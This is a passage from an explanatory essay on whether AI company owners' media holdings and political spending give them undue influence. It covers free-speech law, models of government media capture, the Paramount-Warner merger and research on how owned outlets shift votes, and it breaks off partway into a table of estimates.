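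AI money seems vulnerable to a voter backlash. In a poll of over 3,000 people by Guardrails Action, which campaigns for AI accountability, three quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they found out that the candidate had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC (Landymore, 2026, *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*). That result applies only if voters find out about the money. Super PACs cannot donate to candidates, so they buy advertisements instead, under names such as Leading the Future, which doesn't mention AI.

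If backlash makes open spending less effective, owners have a reason to rely more on their channels, where their influence is harder to see. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the AI super PACs changed tactics in 2026 after a bipartisan backlash. Most crypto and AI money in competitive races still backed losers, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

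### Who decides how much speech is too much

Supporters of the free-speech argument say the government should not be the one to reduce owners' influence, even if owners have too much of it.

In 1974 Congress barred anyone from spending more than $1,000 a year, independently of a campaign, to urge the election or defeat of a particular federal candidate. The Supreme Court struck down the limit in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), along with limits on candidates' spending of their own money. Defenders of the $1,000 limit had argued that it would prevent corruption and make citizens' influence more equal.

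The Court reasoned that spending a candidate has not arranged is worth less to the candidate, "may prove counterproductive", and is less likely to buy a favor. It upheld donor disclosure requirements and limits on direct contributions, where it saw a greater danger of corruption. It also held that restricting some people's speech to raise the relative voice of others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". Citizens have a right to an equal vote whatever their wealth, but the Court refused to extend that principle to an equal share of the debate.

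The justices also saw no principled difference between a spending limit on the public and one on the press. They had already struck down an Alabama ban on election-day editorials and a Florida law that made newspapers print candidates' replies to criticism. If Congress could limit what a rich person spends on persuasion, it might next limit what a newspaper publishes.

The Supreme Court has kept to this reasoning. In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), it said that government may not aim to "level the playing field". In June 2026 it voted six to three to strike down limits on what parties spend in coordination with their candidates. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that parties could now compete "equally under the same rules" (Michigan Public, 2026). He meant that the same rules should apply however much money each side has.

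Supporters of *Buckley* fear that officials would use power over owners to protect themselves. A commission that limited each owner's share of public debate would have to decide how influential each outlet was, and politicians whom those outlets criticize would appoint the commission's members. Gentzkow and Shapiro recall that Nixon told aides the *Washington Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licenses. Of the more than 30 Florida stations in the next renewal cycle, only the *Post*'s two faced challenges, although no direct evidence ties Nixon to those challenges. Well-meant rules can also have unintended effects. Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa argued that the fairness doctrine, which required American broadcasters to present both sides of controversial issues, led radio stations to avoid politics.

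Critics answer that other democracies have taken the risk. A 1996 essay in The New York Review of Books pointed out that every European democracy limited campaign spending. *Buckley* itself leaves room for ownership rules. The Court praised "diverse and antagonistic sources" of information, quoting *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), in which it had applied antitrust law to a news organization. A government can block a merger between two networks without telling either what to broadcast. McGinnis, too, wants strong disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules.

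The First Amendment restrains governments, so it gives a reporter no claim against an owner who blocks her story. It checks owners only by protecting rivals who contradict them, and those rivals need their own money and audience.

### Evidence that would count against the skeptics

The argument that rival owners keep each other in check would be weaker if lobbying records showed AI owners who support opposite parties seeking the same changes to the same AI bills, with no comparable spending against those changes. It would be weaker still if several competing newsrooms had a verified story about an AI company and none published it, because competition should lead at least one of them to publish it.

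Researchers could test whether audiences correct slant by following an outlet before and after a change of owner. If its coverage shifted, most viewers stayed, and their opinions moved with the coverage, those who doubt owners' power would be wrong about that outlet. For a social network, researchers would also need to know how many users wanted to leave but stayed because their contacts were there.

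Voter backlash is easier to test. Researchers could tell some randomly chosen voters who paid for a candidate's advertisements and compare their votes with those of other voters. If the information made no difference, backlash against visible spending would not limit owners' influence as skeptics suppose. A large difference would support the skeptics, but only for elections in which voters can find out who paid.

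The free-speech argument rests partly on a judgment about which danger is worse and partly on a prediction that governments will use spending limits and strict media-ownership rules to punish critical outlets. The prediction can be tested, and the argument would be weaker if countries kept such rules for decades without using them this way.

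## The case that governments have the upper hand over media owners

A government can punish a critical news outlet without new ownership rules if the outlet's owner depends on the government for other business. The Ellisons have data contracts and broadcast licenses to protect, SpaceX launches military satellites, and Amazon rents computing to the Pentagon. Some observers think these ties make it easier for politicians to control an AI billionaire's newsroom than one whose owner has no other business. The result is media capture, in which a government controls news outlets through favors or threats to their owners.

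### How a government buys silence

Gentzkow and Shapiro simplified a bribery model from Besley and Prat's *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (2006). The original model also includes a politician's cost of passing a favor to an owner.

1. A politician in office has done something that would lose her the next election, and *n* outlets have proof of it. If even one publishes, every voter finds out.
2. The outlets that publish share an audience worth *a*. If they all publish, each earns *a*/*n*.
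3. Before publication, she privately offers each outlet a favor for staying silent. Silencing some of them is useless, so she buys all or none.
4. As in the simplified version, each outlet has to receive what an exclusive would be worth to it, which is all of *a*.
5. Each dollar of benefit costs her *τ* dollars in money, effort or reputation. Silence costs *n* × *τ* × *a*, and she buys it if that is no more than *r*, the value to her of staying in office.

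Suppose there are five outlets, an exclusive is worth $40 million, and staying in office is worth $500 million to her.

| What she can offer | *τ* | Cost of one outlet | Cost of all five | Most outlets she could afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, legally risky favors to owners with no other business | 4 | $160m | $800m | 3 |
| Cash, passed on without loss | 1 | $40m | $200m | 12 |
| A regulatory approval that costs her little | 0.2 | $8m | $40m | 62 |

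The five outlets publish in the first case and stay silent in the other two. Having many owners protects the press much less when favors are cheap to deliver.

Besley and Prat expected governments to deliver favors most easily to state broadcasters, unless these were truly independent like the BBC, and fairly easily to owners with other businesses. Their example of such an owner was the carmaker Fiat, whose group controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers until 2003 and could gain from limits on Asian car imports or from new roads. An AI company can similarly gain from a cloud contract or a merger approval. Besley and Prat thought private outlets with many small shareholders would be the hardest to influence.

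Owners profit from capture in this model. If no money is lost in the transfer, the five outlets receive $200 million for withholding a story that would have earned them $40 million in total. The politician gains a net $300 million, and voters keep a bad leader. Besley and Prat also assume that the politician makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, which gives her all the bargaining power. The model therefore explains when capture happens, but it can't show that governments have the upper hand over owners.

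Two extensions matter for AI. In the first, outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, and the politician only has to pay the few that spend enough to find the story, so she captures the best newsrooms. Few newsrooms can investigate an AI company, so there may be few to silence. In the second, the politician rewards outlets with access, such as an exclusive interview. She gives up nothing by granting it, but it is worth less to each outlet as more outlets receive it.

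Besley and Prat compared 88 countries. Where the state owned a large share of the newspaper market, the president or prime minister had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. Where five newspapers held more than three quarters of the market, the average was 10.8 years, compared with 5.3. Besley and Prat called this evidence crude and warned against reading it as cause and effect. The causation could also run the other way, because a leader who stays in office for decades has time to take over newspapers.

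Threats, which the model leaves out, would further reduce what a government has to pay for an owner's silence. An owner who would lose a $10 billion contract by publishing a story worth $40 million has a strong reason to drop the story.

### The Washington Post's missing endorsement

On October 25, 2024, eleven days before the presidential election, the *Washington Post*'s publisher, William Lewis, announced that the newspaper would not endorse a candidate in that race or any later one. The *Post* had endorsed a candidate in almost every presidential election since 1976. Its reporters wrote that editorial staff had drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris and that Bezos had decided not to publish one. Lewis said Bezos had not read a draft. On the day of the announcement, executives of Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company, met Trump.

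Bezos defended the decision in the *Post* three days later. He argued that endorsements do not change elections but make a newspaper look biased, and said he wished he had acted earlier. He wrote that he had consulted neither campaign and had not known about the Blue Origin meeting beforehand.

Critics inferred that Jeff Bezos was protecting his companies when he stopped The Washington Post from endorsing a presidential candidate in 2024. He had reason to know what a hostile president could cost them. In 2019 Amazon sued, alleging that it had lost a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion because Trump disliked him. But nobody has produced evidence of a threat or an offer from the Trump campaign, and there would be none if an owner acted before anyone asked. About 250,000 subscribers canceled within days. At an assumed $100 a year each, that would be $25 million in annual revenue,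 which is small compared with such a contract.

### Paramount's settlement and the first merger

Trump sued CBS on October 31, 2024, accusing *60 Minutes* of deceptively editing an interview with Harris. He first asked for $10 billion and later for $20 billion. CBS said the case had no merit. By then, Skydance had agreed to buy CBS's parent company, Paramount, and needed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to approve the transfer of CBS's broadcast licenses. In November, Brendan Carr, whom Trump had just picked to lead the FCC, said that a complaint about the same interview would probably come up in the FCC's review of the merger.

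Paramount settled on July 1, 2025, for $16 million. The money went to Trump's future presidential library and his legal costs. Paramount did not apologize, and it said the settlement had nothing to do with the merger. The commission approved the $8 billion deal on July 24, two to one.

Carr, a regulator, publicly connected the interview to the merger. Many people concluded that money was traded for approval, but that remains an inference. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which defends journalists' rights, called the settlement "spineless" and noted that three US senators had already begun investigating whether such a payment would break bribery laws. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on Trump's claims.

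To win approval, Skydance promised to include a range of political viewpoints in CBS's programming, have no diversity programs, and employ an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias. The commission's one Democrat, Anna Gomez, voted against the deal and objected to this control over newsroom decisions. David Ellison gave the ombudsman's job to Kenneth Weinstein, whom CJR's *The CEOs of Everything* (2025) described as a "right-wing think-tanker". The conditions did not include appointing Bari Weiss. CBS and Weiss deny that her changes are biased.

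It is hard to tell whether the conditions forced Ellison to do anything he did not want to. On July 17, a week before the approval, CBS announced that it would end Stephen Colbert's late-night show, just after Colbert had called the settlement a bribe. CBS said the decision was purely financial, and the press reported that the show was losing about $40 million a year, so a political or a financial motive is plausible.

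Trump also collected money from most of the other American owners. Meta agreed to pay $25 million in January 2025, X about $10 million in February and YouTube $24.5 million in September to settle suits over the suspension of his accounts after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Many lawyers thought these suits were weak because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. With Paramount's payment, the total is about $75 million. The payments look like tribute, which supports the view that owners are easy to pressure. But they were tiny compared with what the companies had at stake. Paramount's was 0.2 percent of the value of the Skydance deal, so critics of the owners can argue that it bought goodwill cheaply.

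### CNN and the second merger

Trump had publicly urged the sale of CNN and repeatedly praised the Ellisons, according to Michigan Public's *States sue to stop Paramount-Warner Bros blockbuster merger* (2026). Netflix first agreed to buy much of Warner Bros. Discovery, but not CNN. Paramount then raised its offer for the whole company, and Netflix withdrew.

The Justice Department closed its investigation of the merger on June 12, 2026, and Axios' *DOJ approves Paramount Skydance-Warner Bros. Discovery merger* (2026) reported that the department set no conditions. The department said career staff led the eight-month review, which collected over two million documents. It found that Paramount and Warner Bros. were latecomers to streaming and would compete better together against larger services. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that senior officials had rushed the approval through before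 career lawyers who were considering a lawsuit could intervene. The departing antitrust chief denied this.

The states' lawsuit, led by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on July 13. Bonta said the Justice Department was "just picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg's *Bonta Calls DOJ's Statement on Paramount Deal 'Shameless'* (2026). Paramount said Bonta's suit was political. He denied this, the Washington Examiner reported in *Rob Bonta denies antitrust lawsuit against Paramount-Warner Bros. merger is about politics* (2026). By July 24, the companies had agreed to wait until June 2027 or a court ruling, the California Attorney General's office announced.

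The delay gave the states strong leverage over Paramount. From October 1, Paramount would owe Warner's shareholders about $650 million for every 90 days the deal was delayed, or roughly $7 million a day, and it would owe Warner $7 billion if the deal did not close by the following June 4. Paramount settled on September 21. A judge approved the terms on September 30, and the merger closed six days later.

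In its settlement with states over the Warner buyout, Paramount promised to spend at least $1.5 billion more on American film production over five years, release at least 30 films a year, give $47.5 million to workers who lose their jobs, and negotiate Paramount's and Warner's basic cable channels separately. Paramount's directors, chaired by David Ellison, would appoint the five journalists on the new editorial board for CBS and CNN and receive their reports (Grantham-Philips, *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner buyout*, 2026). Colorado and Washington refused to sign that part. The Freedom of the Press Foundation called the terms "worthless" (Bryant, *Freedom of the Press Foundation Slams 'Worthless' CBS-CNN Paramount Settlement Details*, 2026).

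Neither the Justice Department nor the states treated the number of independent newsrooms as a competition question. The department examined streaming, cable television and films. The states' suit covered film distribution and the licensing of basic cable channels, according to *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit to Block $110 Billion Warner Bros./Paramount Merger* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office. Besley and Prat noted twenty years earlier that competition authorities were often reluctant to consider media pluralism in merger reviews, partly because it is hard to measure.

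The FCC's staff had approved the merger's Gulf funding on September 17 without putting it to the commissioners. Funds from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had reportedly committed $24 billion for indirect, nonvoting stakes, and Paramount expected them to own nearly half the equity. The staff also granted Paramount's request to go as high as 100 percent, to allow for later investments. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *FCC grants Paramount's indirect ownership request for Gulf funds*, reported Gomez's objection that such money "secures influence over what gets said and made". Paramount replied that the funds would have no say in how it was run. Even without a vote, a foreign government can refuse to invest again, so the merged company may have to please more than one government.

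The Ellisons and the Trump administration mostly wanted the same outcome, so the CNN case can't show which of them was stronger. Different parts of government had different aims in this case, as the federal executive cleared the deal while twelve states delayed it until they won concessions.

### When pressure falls short

Owners sometimes have reasons to resist. Disney's ABC suspended Jimmy Kimmel's show on September 17, 2025, after Carr publicly threatened broadcasters over Kimmel's remarks about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. Disney brought him back six days later. CJR reported that the cancellation rate rose from 4 to 8 percent at Disney+ and from 5 to 10 percent at Hulu between August and September. Disney also announced a price rise in September, so the boycott over the suspension may not explain the whole increase. In the model, an owner with a larger audience at stake is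 harder to silence.

A government may also need a media owner's other companies. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's federal contracts. Musk said SpaceX would retire the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts to the space station, but withdrew that threat within hours. A week later he said he regretted some of his posts. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that a federal review had found most of SpaceX's contracts vital to the Pentagon and NASA, and the company kept its contracts.

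Courts can stop officials too. In 2017 the Justice Department sued to block AT&T's purchase of CNN's parent company, a deal Trump had opposed, and lost. Makan Delrahim, who ran that case and denied that politics had driven it, is now Paramount's chief legal officer.

### Vladimir Gusinsky and NTV

Russia shows how far a state can go against a media owner when courts do not stop it. Vladimir Gusinsky, a banker, founded NTV in 1993 and made it the country's leading private television network. NTV helped Boris Yeltsin win re-election in 1996 and received the right to broadcast all day on its channel later that year. It then reported critically on the war in Chechnya, backed Vladimir Putin's rivals in the 1999 parliamentary election and mocked Putin with a puppet.

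Armed police raided the offices of Gusinsky's company, Media-Most, on May 11, 2000, four days after Putin's inauguration. In June prosecutors jailed Gusinsky for three days on a fraud charge. On July 20 he agreed to sell Media-Most to the media arm of Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, for $300 million and the cancellation of $473 million in debt. The press minister signed an annex promising to end the prosecution. Prosecutors dropped the case within days. Gusinsky left the country and renounced the sale, saying he had signed under duress.

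Gazprom then used its shareholding to take control of the network. It replaced NTV's board on April 3, 2001, and its managers and guards occupied the studios on April 14. Many of the journalists moved to TV-6, another tycoon's channel, which went off the air in January 2002 after a minority shareholder won a court order to liquidate it.

Gazprom and Putin called the NTV affair a business dispute, and the debts were real. Gazprom had guaranteed Media-Most's loans and repaid $211 million of them. But the government's motive is better documented than in any of the American cases. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the authorities had used Gusinsky's detention as part of a commercial bargaining strategy.

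Gusinsky's bargain with Yeltsin did not protect him from Yeltsin's successor. Owners of AI companies who make a deal with one administration face the same risk at the next election. American owners, however, can challenge a prosecution or a canceled contract before judges the president can't dismiss.

### Who gains, and whether new powers would help

People who fear media owners and people who fear governments expect different stories about AI to go unpublished. An owner would want to bury a safety failure at his own company, while officials might care more about hiding how the police or the army use the AI they buy from him. If outlets dropped stories that embarrassed the government but did their owner's business no harm, the government would look like the stronger party. When the owner and the government both want light regulation of AI, coverage alone can't show which has more influence.

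People who fear owners often want stricter merger reviews, ownership limits or a regulator with wider powers, but those who fear governments reply that each approval an owner needs is another favor an official can trade. Besley and Prat suggest asking whether a reform increases the number of independent news producers and whether it makes favors harder to pass to them. A fixed rule barring large government contractors from owning news networks would make favors harder to pass, though it might leave fewer people able to afford a network. A rule letting officials approve each owner "in the public interest", the phrase the FCC's staff used for the Gulf funds, would do badly because officials could trade approvals for coverage.

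Besley and Prat also warn that limits on foreign ownership can make it easier for a government to capture the media, because foreign owners depend less on that government. They were not discussing state investors such as the Gulf funds.

Critics of the owners can answer that American officials needed no new powers to pressure Paramount. Trump sued under existing law, and the FCC has long had to approve transfers of broadcast licenses. Both tools would remain if ownership were left unregulated.

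## How far owned news outlets change votes

An owner's or government's control of a newsroom affects elections only if the coverage changes how people vote. That is hard to measure because people choose their news. Fox News viewers vote Republican more often than CNN viewers do, but many of them were Republicans before they started watching. So economists look for cases where some people could get a channel and similar people could not, purely by chance, such as because of a cable company's schedule or a hill that blocked the signal.

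### The persuasion rate

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, put the results of very different studies on one scale. The persuasion rate is the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whose behavior it changes. To estimate it, researchers compare a treatment group (T), which had access to the message, with a control group (C), which mostly did not:

*f* = 100 × (*y*T − *y*C) / (*e*T − *e*C) × 1 / (1 − *y*0)

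- *f* is the persuasion rate, in percent.
- *y*T and *y*C are the shares of each group that did what the message urged, such as voting for a candidate.
- *e*T and *e*C are the shares of each group that received the message.
- *y*0 is the share that would have done it without any message. Researchers can rarely observe this, so they usually use *y*C instead.

Suppose a get-out-the-vote mailing reaches 10 percent of the treatment group and nobody in the control group. Turnout is 80 percent in the control group and 81 percent in the treatment group. The persuasion rate is 100 × 0.01 / 0.10 × 1 / 0.20, or 50 percent. The mailing raised the group's turnout by only one point, but half the recipients who would otherwise have stayed home voted because of it.

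A channel's persuasion rate can be used to estimate how many votes it changes. If a channel has a persuasion rate of 10 percent and reaches 20 percent of voters, half of whom already support its candidate, it persuades 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 1 percent, of the electorate. An outlet with a small audience can therefore change few votes even if its persuasion rate is high.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow found persuasion rates of roughly 10 to 20 percent for partisan news. The rate was 11.6 percent for Fox News and 10.2 percent for NTV, the Russian network that Gusinsky later lost. NTV's rate is from the 1999 parliamentary election, when it was the only major network not backing the government's party and only some regions could receive it. The *Washington Post*, years before Bezos bought it, had the highest rate, at 20 percent. Researchers gave randomly chosen households in northeastern Virginia a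 subscription a month before the 2005 election for governor, then asked them how they had voted. Other households received the conservative *Washington Times* and also moved toward the Democrat, though not by a statistically significant amount. Both newspapers may have carried news that made the Democrat look good, in which case the 20 percent has little to do with slant.

Gentzkow and Shapiro found that partisan newspapers had no significant effect on the Republican share of the vote between 1868 and 1940. All these persuasion rates may also be too high, because the usual formula often overstates the chance that a message leads someone to act who would not have acted without it (*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*).

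Brian Knight and Chun-Fang Chiang found that a newspaper's endorsement moves voters when it is a surprise, but has no significant effect when the newspaper always backs the same party. The *Post* had endorsed only Democrats for president since 1976, so the Harris endorsement that Bezos stopped it from publishing in 2024 would probably have changed few votes, as he argued. The refusal to endorse was a surprise, but nobody has measured how readers interpreted it.

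### Attention shares

A persuasion rate measures the effect an outlet has already had, but judging a merger requires knowing what the new owner could do. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) defines an outlet's power as its ability to make voters choose differently than they would if reporting were unbiased, and calculates an upper limit on it from survey data about which news sources each person follows.

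Prat's 2015 working version sets out the simplest case step by step.

1. Each voter divides attention equally among the sources he or she follows. Someone who follows four sources gives each a quarter. An owner's attention share, *a*, is the average of these fractions over all voters.
2. Each voter remembers one news item about the election. The owner wants candidate A to win, so his outlets publish only items that favor A, and his audience does not suspect anything.
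3. The fraction *a* of voters who remember an item from the owner's outlets vote for A. The remaining 1 − *a* remember an honest item, and a fraction *σ* of those items favor B, the better candidate.
4. B's share of the vote is therefore (1 − *a*) × *σ*, and A can win as long as this is no more than half. With honest reporting B would have won by a margin of 2*σ* − 1. The largest margin the owner can overturn is *a* / (1 − *a*).

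An owner with 25 percent of voters' attention has a power of 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.333. With honest reporting, candidate B would win by 66.7 percent to 33.3 percent. With the owner's outlets against her, she gets three quarters of 66.7 percent, which is 50 percent.

Attention share, unlike audience size, depends on what else people follow. A channel that 30 percent of voters watch has an attention share of 30 percent if they follow nothing else, and 10 percent if each of them follows two other sources. Using a 2012 Pew Research Center survey, Prat found that Murdoch's News Corp could in theory overturn a margin of 22 points, Comcast (NBC's owner) 15 points, and Time Warner, which then owned CNN, 12 points. The *New York Times* ranked tenth. Kennedy and Prat (2019) computed the same index for other countries. According to Columbia Business School's *Who Controls the Votes?* (2018), about a dozen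 media organizations could swing a close American election.

These figures are for the worst case, in which voters never notice the slant or switch channels, no rival pushes the other way, and the owner doesn't care about money or reputation. Prat also made a second calculation, in which only some voters are naive and the rest see through the slant completely. To match the measured effect of Fox News in 2000, only 8.5 percent of voters had to be naive, which gave News Corp about a 9 percent chance of swinging a presidential election. But when Prat used a larger estimate of Fox's influence, from an early draft by Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu, more than 80 percent had to be naive, roughly ten times as many.

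The measure can still give a rough idea of what the Ellisons acquired. In Prat's 2012 data, a merged ABC and CBS would have had a power of 0.106, which implies a joint attention share of 9.6 percent. If CBS accounted for half of that, adding Time Warner's 10.7 percent gives a share of about 15.5 percent and a power of 0.18. The combined company would have ranked above Comcast and below News Corp. With 8.5 percent of voters naive, the company could overturn a margin of about 1.3 points. Audiences have changed a great deal since 2012, so a regulator would need to repeat the calculation with a new survey. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* proposed that merger reviews do this, whatever medium the companies use.

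### Fox News

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996, and cable companies added it town by town. Whether a town had Fox by 2000 depended largely on which cable company served it and when that company had signed a contract. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), used these differences to compare 9,256 towns. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that got Fox than in similar towns that did not. Voting trends in the two groups had not been diverging before Fox launched, so cable companies were probably not just adding the channel where voters were already moving toward Republicans.

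The persuasion rate depends on who counts as a viewer. It was 3 to 8 percent counting everyone who remembered watching Fox in the past week, and 11 to 28 percent counting only people whose diaries showed at least one full half hour of Fox.

Fox also raised the Republican vote for the Senate by 0.7 points, although it barely covered most of those races. This may matter more to an owner than the presidential result, since a channel that shifts people's general political loyalties can affect races it doesn't cover. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which is consistent with the view that competition limits a channel's influence.

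The main weakness of DellaVigna and Kaplan's study of Fox News is its data. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used better records and found that nearly 40 percent of the places the study had counted as lacking Fox actually had it. Correcting the data lowers the estimated effect on the presidential vote to between 0.26 and 0.36 percentage points.

By 2008 almost every cable system carried Fox, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu instead used Fox's channel number. People watch a channel more if its number is low, and cable companies often assigned numbers in the order new channels signed up. Fox's number did not predict how people in an area had voted in 1996, or how much satellite subscribers there, who all had the same lineup, watched Fox. A moderately lower number led people to watch about two and a half more minutes of Fox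 a week, which raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among those who watched the extra minutes.

To estimate how viewing time affects elections, Martin and Yurukoglu built a model in which viewers pick channels they agree with and then drift toward those channels' views. In the model, removing Fox from cable would have cut the Republican presidential vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The first figure is close to the corrected estimate from the town comparison. The last is hard to believe without more evidence, because it implies that John McCain would have won about 40 percent of the two-party vote instead of 46, nearly as bad a defeat as Walter Mondale's in 1984. The experiment measured the effect of a few extra minutes of viewing a week, and the model extrapolates from that to an entire audience over many years.

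The model also estimates how far a politically determined owner could move votes. In 2008, the difference between the most pro-Republican and most pro-Democratic versions of CNN was 18.6 points of vote share, compared with 15.7 for Fox, because CNN had a large and varied audience. For a single owner of CNN, Fox and MSNBC, the difference was 28.9 points. These are worst cases, like Prat's. All three channels would have drawn the most viewers with a slant near the political center, so an owner who turned CNN into a campaign tool would lose audience. Fox accepted that loss, and by 2008 its slant was slightly past the point that won Republicans the most votes. Skydance has less room to do the same because of its heavy debts, although a small shift at CNN would cost it little.

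### Stations that change hands

The Ellisons bought existing channels, whereas Fox was a new one, so the closest American parallel is the Sinclair Broadcast Group, a conservative company that has been buying local television stations for decades and makes them run segments it produces centrally. In September 2017 it took over the stations of a smaller group, Bonten. Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain compared their newscasts with those of rival stations in the same cities. Under Sinclair, the share of airtime given to national politics rose by about three percentage points, an increase of roughly a quarter, mostly at the expense of local politics. The language of the coverage also moved to the right. The drop in ratings was too small to distinguish from chance.

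This study covered only a few months and one unusual owner. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) therefore examined 216 purchases by the three largest owners of local stations. Sinclair cut coverage of local events and politicians by about 10 percent. Nexstar, which is about as large, increased it by a similar amount, and Gray Television's purchases had no detectable effect. So the effect on local news depended on the buyer, which fits poorly with Gentzkow and Shapiro's finding that a newspaper's owner makes no detectable difference to its slant. But newspapers and television may differ, and Sinclair is unusually political.

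Ratings at Sinclair's new stations did not fall measurably, although the newscasts carried less local news and 6.4 percent more advertising. Martin and colleagues concluded that audiences only weakly limit what owners do to the news. This weakens the argument that people leave a slanted outlet. Local newscasts also carry weather, sport and crime, and a viewer who wants the forecast may put up with the politics.

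The researchers found no effect on whether people knew who represented them in Congress, which they attributed to limits on station ownership. Federal rules generally stop one company from owning more than one of the four largest stations in a city, so a purchase changes only about one newscast in four. People did know more about a member of Congress where coverage of that member was greater across the whole local market. The null result is therefore partly due to the ownership limits, so it is not a good argument for removing them.

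The largest claim about Sinclair's effect on votes comes from the economist Antonela Miho's *Small screen, big echo?* (2023), which examines Sinclair's turn toward conservative coverage shortly before the 2004 election. In counties where its stations made that change, the Republican share of the two-party presidential vote rose by about 2 points in 2012 and by 4 to 5 points in 2016 and 2020. Those counties had not been trending Republican beforehand. In a national survey, voters exposed to Sinclair were more likely to vote Republican in 2016, and those without a college degree expressed more hostility to foreigners, but support for traditional Republican policies did not grow.

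The Republican gain that appears in 2012 and doubles in 2016 could reflect slow persuasion or Donald Trump's candidacy. Sinclair's stations are concentrated in smaller, poorer and less racially diverse places, and such places swung toward Trump for many reasons that Miho's controls may not fully capture. Another analysis, of the stations Sinclair bought between 2012 and 2017, found that its arrival hurt Republicans' chances in presidential contests, though not in House races. Sinclair's effect on content is well established, but its effect on votes will remain unclear until someone reconciles these results.

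The effect of CBS News under Bari Weiss on votes will be even harder to measure. Researchers can compare a local station that was bought with rivals in the same city and similar stations elsewhere that were not, but a national newscast changes for every household at once, so there is no control group. CNN changed hands only four weeks before the 2026 midterms. Researchers could again use channel numbers, or survey the same viewers repeatedly, but either method would take years.

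### Israel Hayom

In 2007 the American casino owner Sheldon Adelson founded *Israel Hayom*, a free daily newspaper distributed across Israel. It supported Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, and within a few years was the country's most widely read newspaper. Of the cases here, it is the closest to a pure political investment, because a free newspaper does not need readers who like it enough to pay.

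In *How the Ultrarich Use Media Ownership as a Political Investment* (2022), Guy Grossman, Yotam Margalit and Tamar Mitts tracked exposure to Sheldon Adelson's newspaper, *Israel Hayom*, and election results place by place. Where more people read it, the vote moved to the right, and Netanyahu's party, Likud, gained most. They concluded that the newspaper played a real part in the right's long dominance of Israeli politics. But Adelson's staff decided where to hand out copies and people decided whether to take one, so the method would exaggerate the newspaper's influence if it spread fastest in places that were about to turn right anyway. Comparing each place with its own past removes fixed differences between places, but not differences in their political trends.

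The Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported in 2017 that *Israel Hayom* had lost about 730 million shekels, or $190 million, between 2007 and 2014. That is about two thirds of what Musk spent on the 2024 American elections, and it paid for seven years of daily coverage. The two sums did not buy comparable audiences, because Israel is a much smaller country.

### Berlusconi's channels and the viewers who left

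Silvio Berlusconi's private television group, Mediaset, expanded across Italy in the early 1980s, more than a decade before he ran for office. At first it broadcast mostly films, soap operas, cartoons and quiz shows, with almost no news. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei compared towns that could receive it before 1985 with towns that got it later, using transmitter locations and terrain to isolate differences in access that were due to chance. In 1994 Berlusconi's new party did about one percentage point better in towns with early access, and this advantage lasted for five elections.

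The effect was strongest among the heaviest viewers, who had been children or already elderly when the channels arrived. Those exposed as children later did worse on literacy and numeracy tests and took less interest in civic life. Durante and his colleagues argued that this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's simple style of campaigning. Since both groups of towns had Mediaset by 1994, the study measures only the effect of getting the channels a few years earlier, and the network's total influence could have been larger. Berlusconi did not plan this effect, and an owner's channel can win him support years before he has any political use for it.

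Italy's later switch from analog to digital television gave a more direct test of how Berlusconi's news coverage affected votes. The switch took place region by region between 2008 and 2012 and multiplied the number of free channels about tenfold. Until then, most viewers had depended on Berlusconi's three channels and on public ones that his government could influence. *Telecracy* (2015), by Guglielmo Barone, Francesco D'Acunto and Gaia Narciso, compared towns in Piedmont that had switched before the 2010 regional election with towns that had not. The vote for Berlusconi's coalition was 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points lower in the towns that had switched. At least a fifth of digital television users had changed their vote.

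That is a very large effect, and the comparison of neighboring towns is convincing. But it comes from one region and one election, and the exact cause is uncertain because digital television brought more entertainment as well as more varied news. The effect also came from ending control over most of what a country watches, and no American owner has that much control.

When Berlusconi returned to power in Italy in 2001, news on the public channels moved to the right. Durante and Knight (2012) found in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* that some left-leaning viewers moved from the main public channel, Rai 1, to Rai 3, which the left still controlled, while right-leaning viewers watched and trusted public news more than before. The switching offset only part of the change in content, and Prat describes the people who switched as a minority. This partly supports the skeptics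 who rely on audiences to discipline owners. Viewers who disagreed with the new slant could find another channel, but those who did not notice or mind it stayed and heard more of it.

### When these effects decide an election

The table applies several of the estimates to a two-candidate race with 5 million voters, as if the whole electorate resembled the people studied. A close race here has a margin of 1 point (50,000 votes) and a lopsided one 10 points (500,000 votes). Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes.

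| Estimate | Shift in vote share (points) | Votes switched | Change in margin | Reverses the 1-point race? | Reverses the 10-point race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox in 2000, corrected low figure (Martin and Yurukoglu) | 0.26 | 13,000 | 26,000 | No | No |
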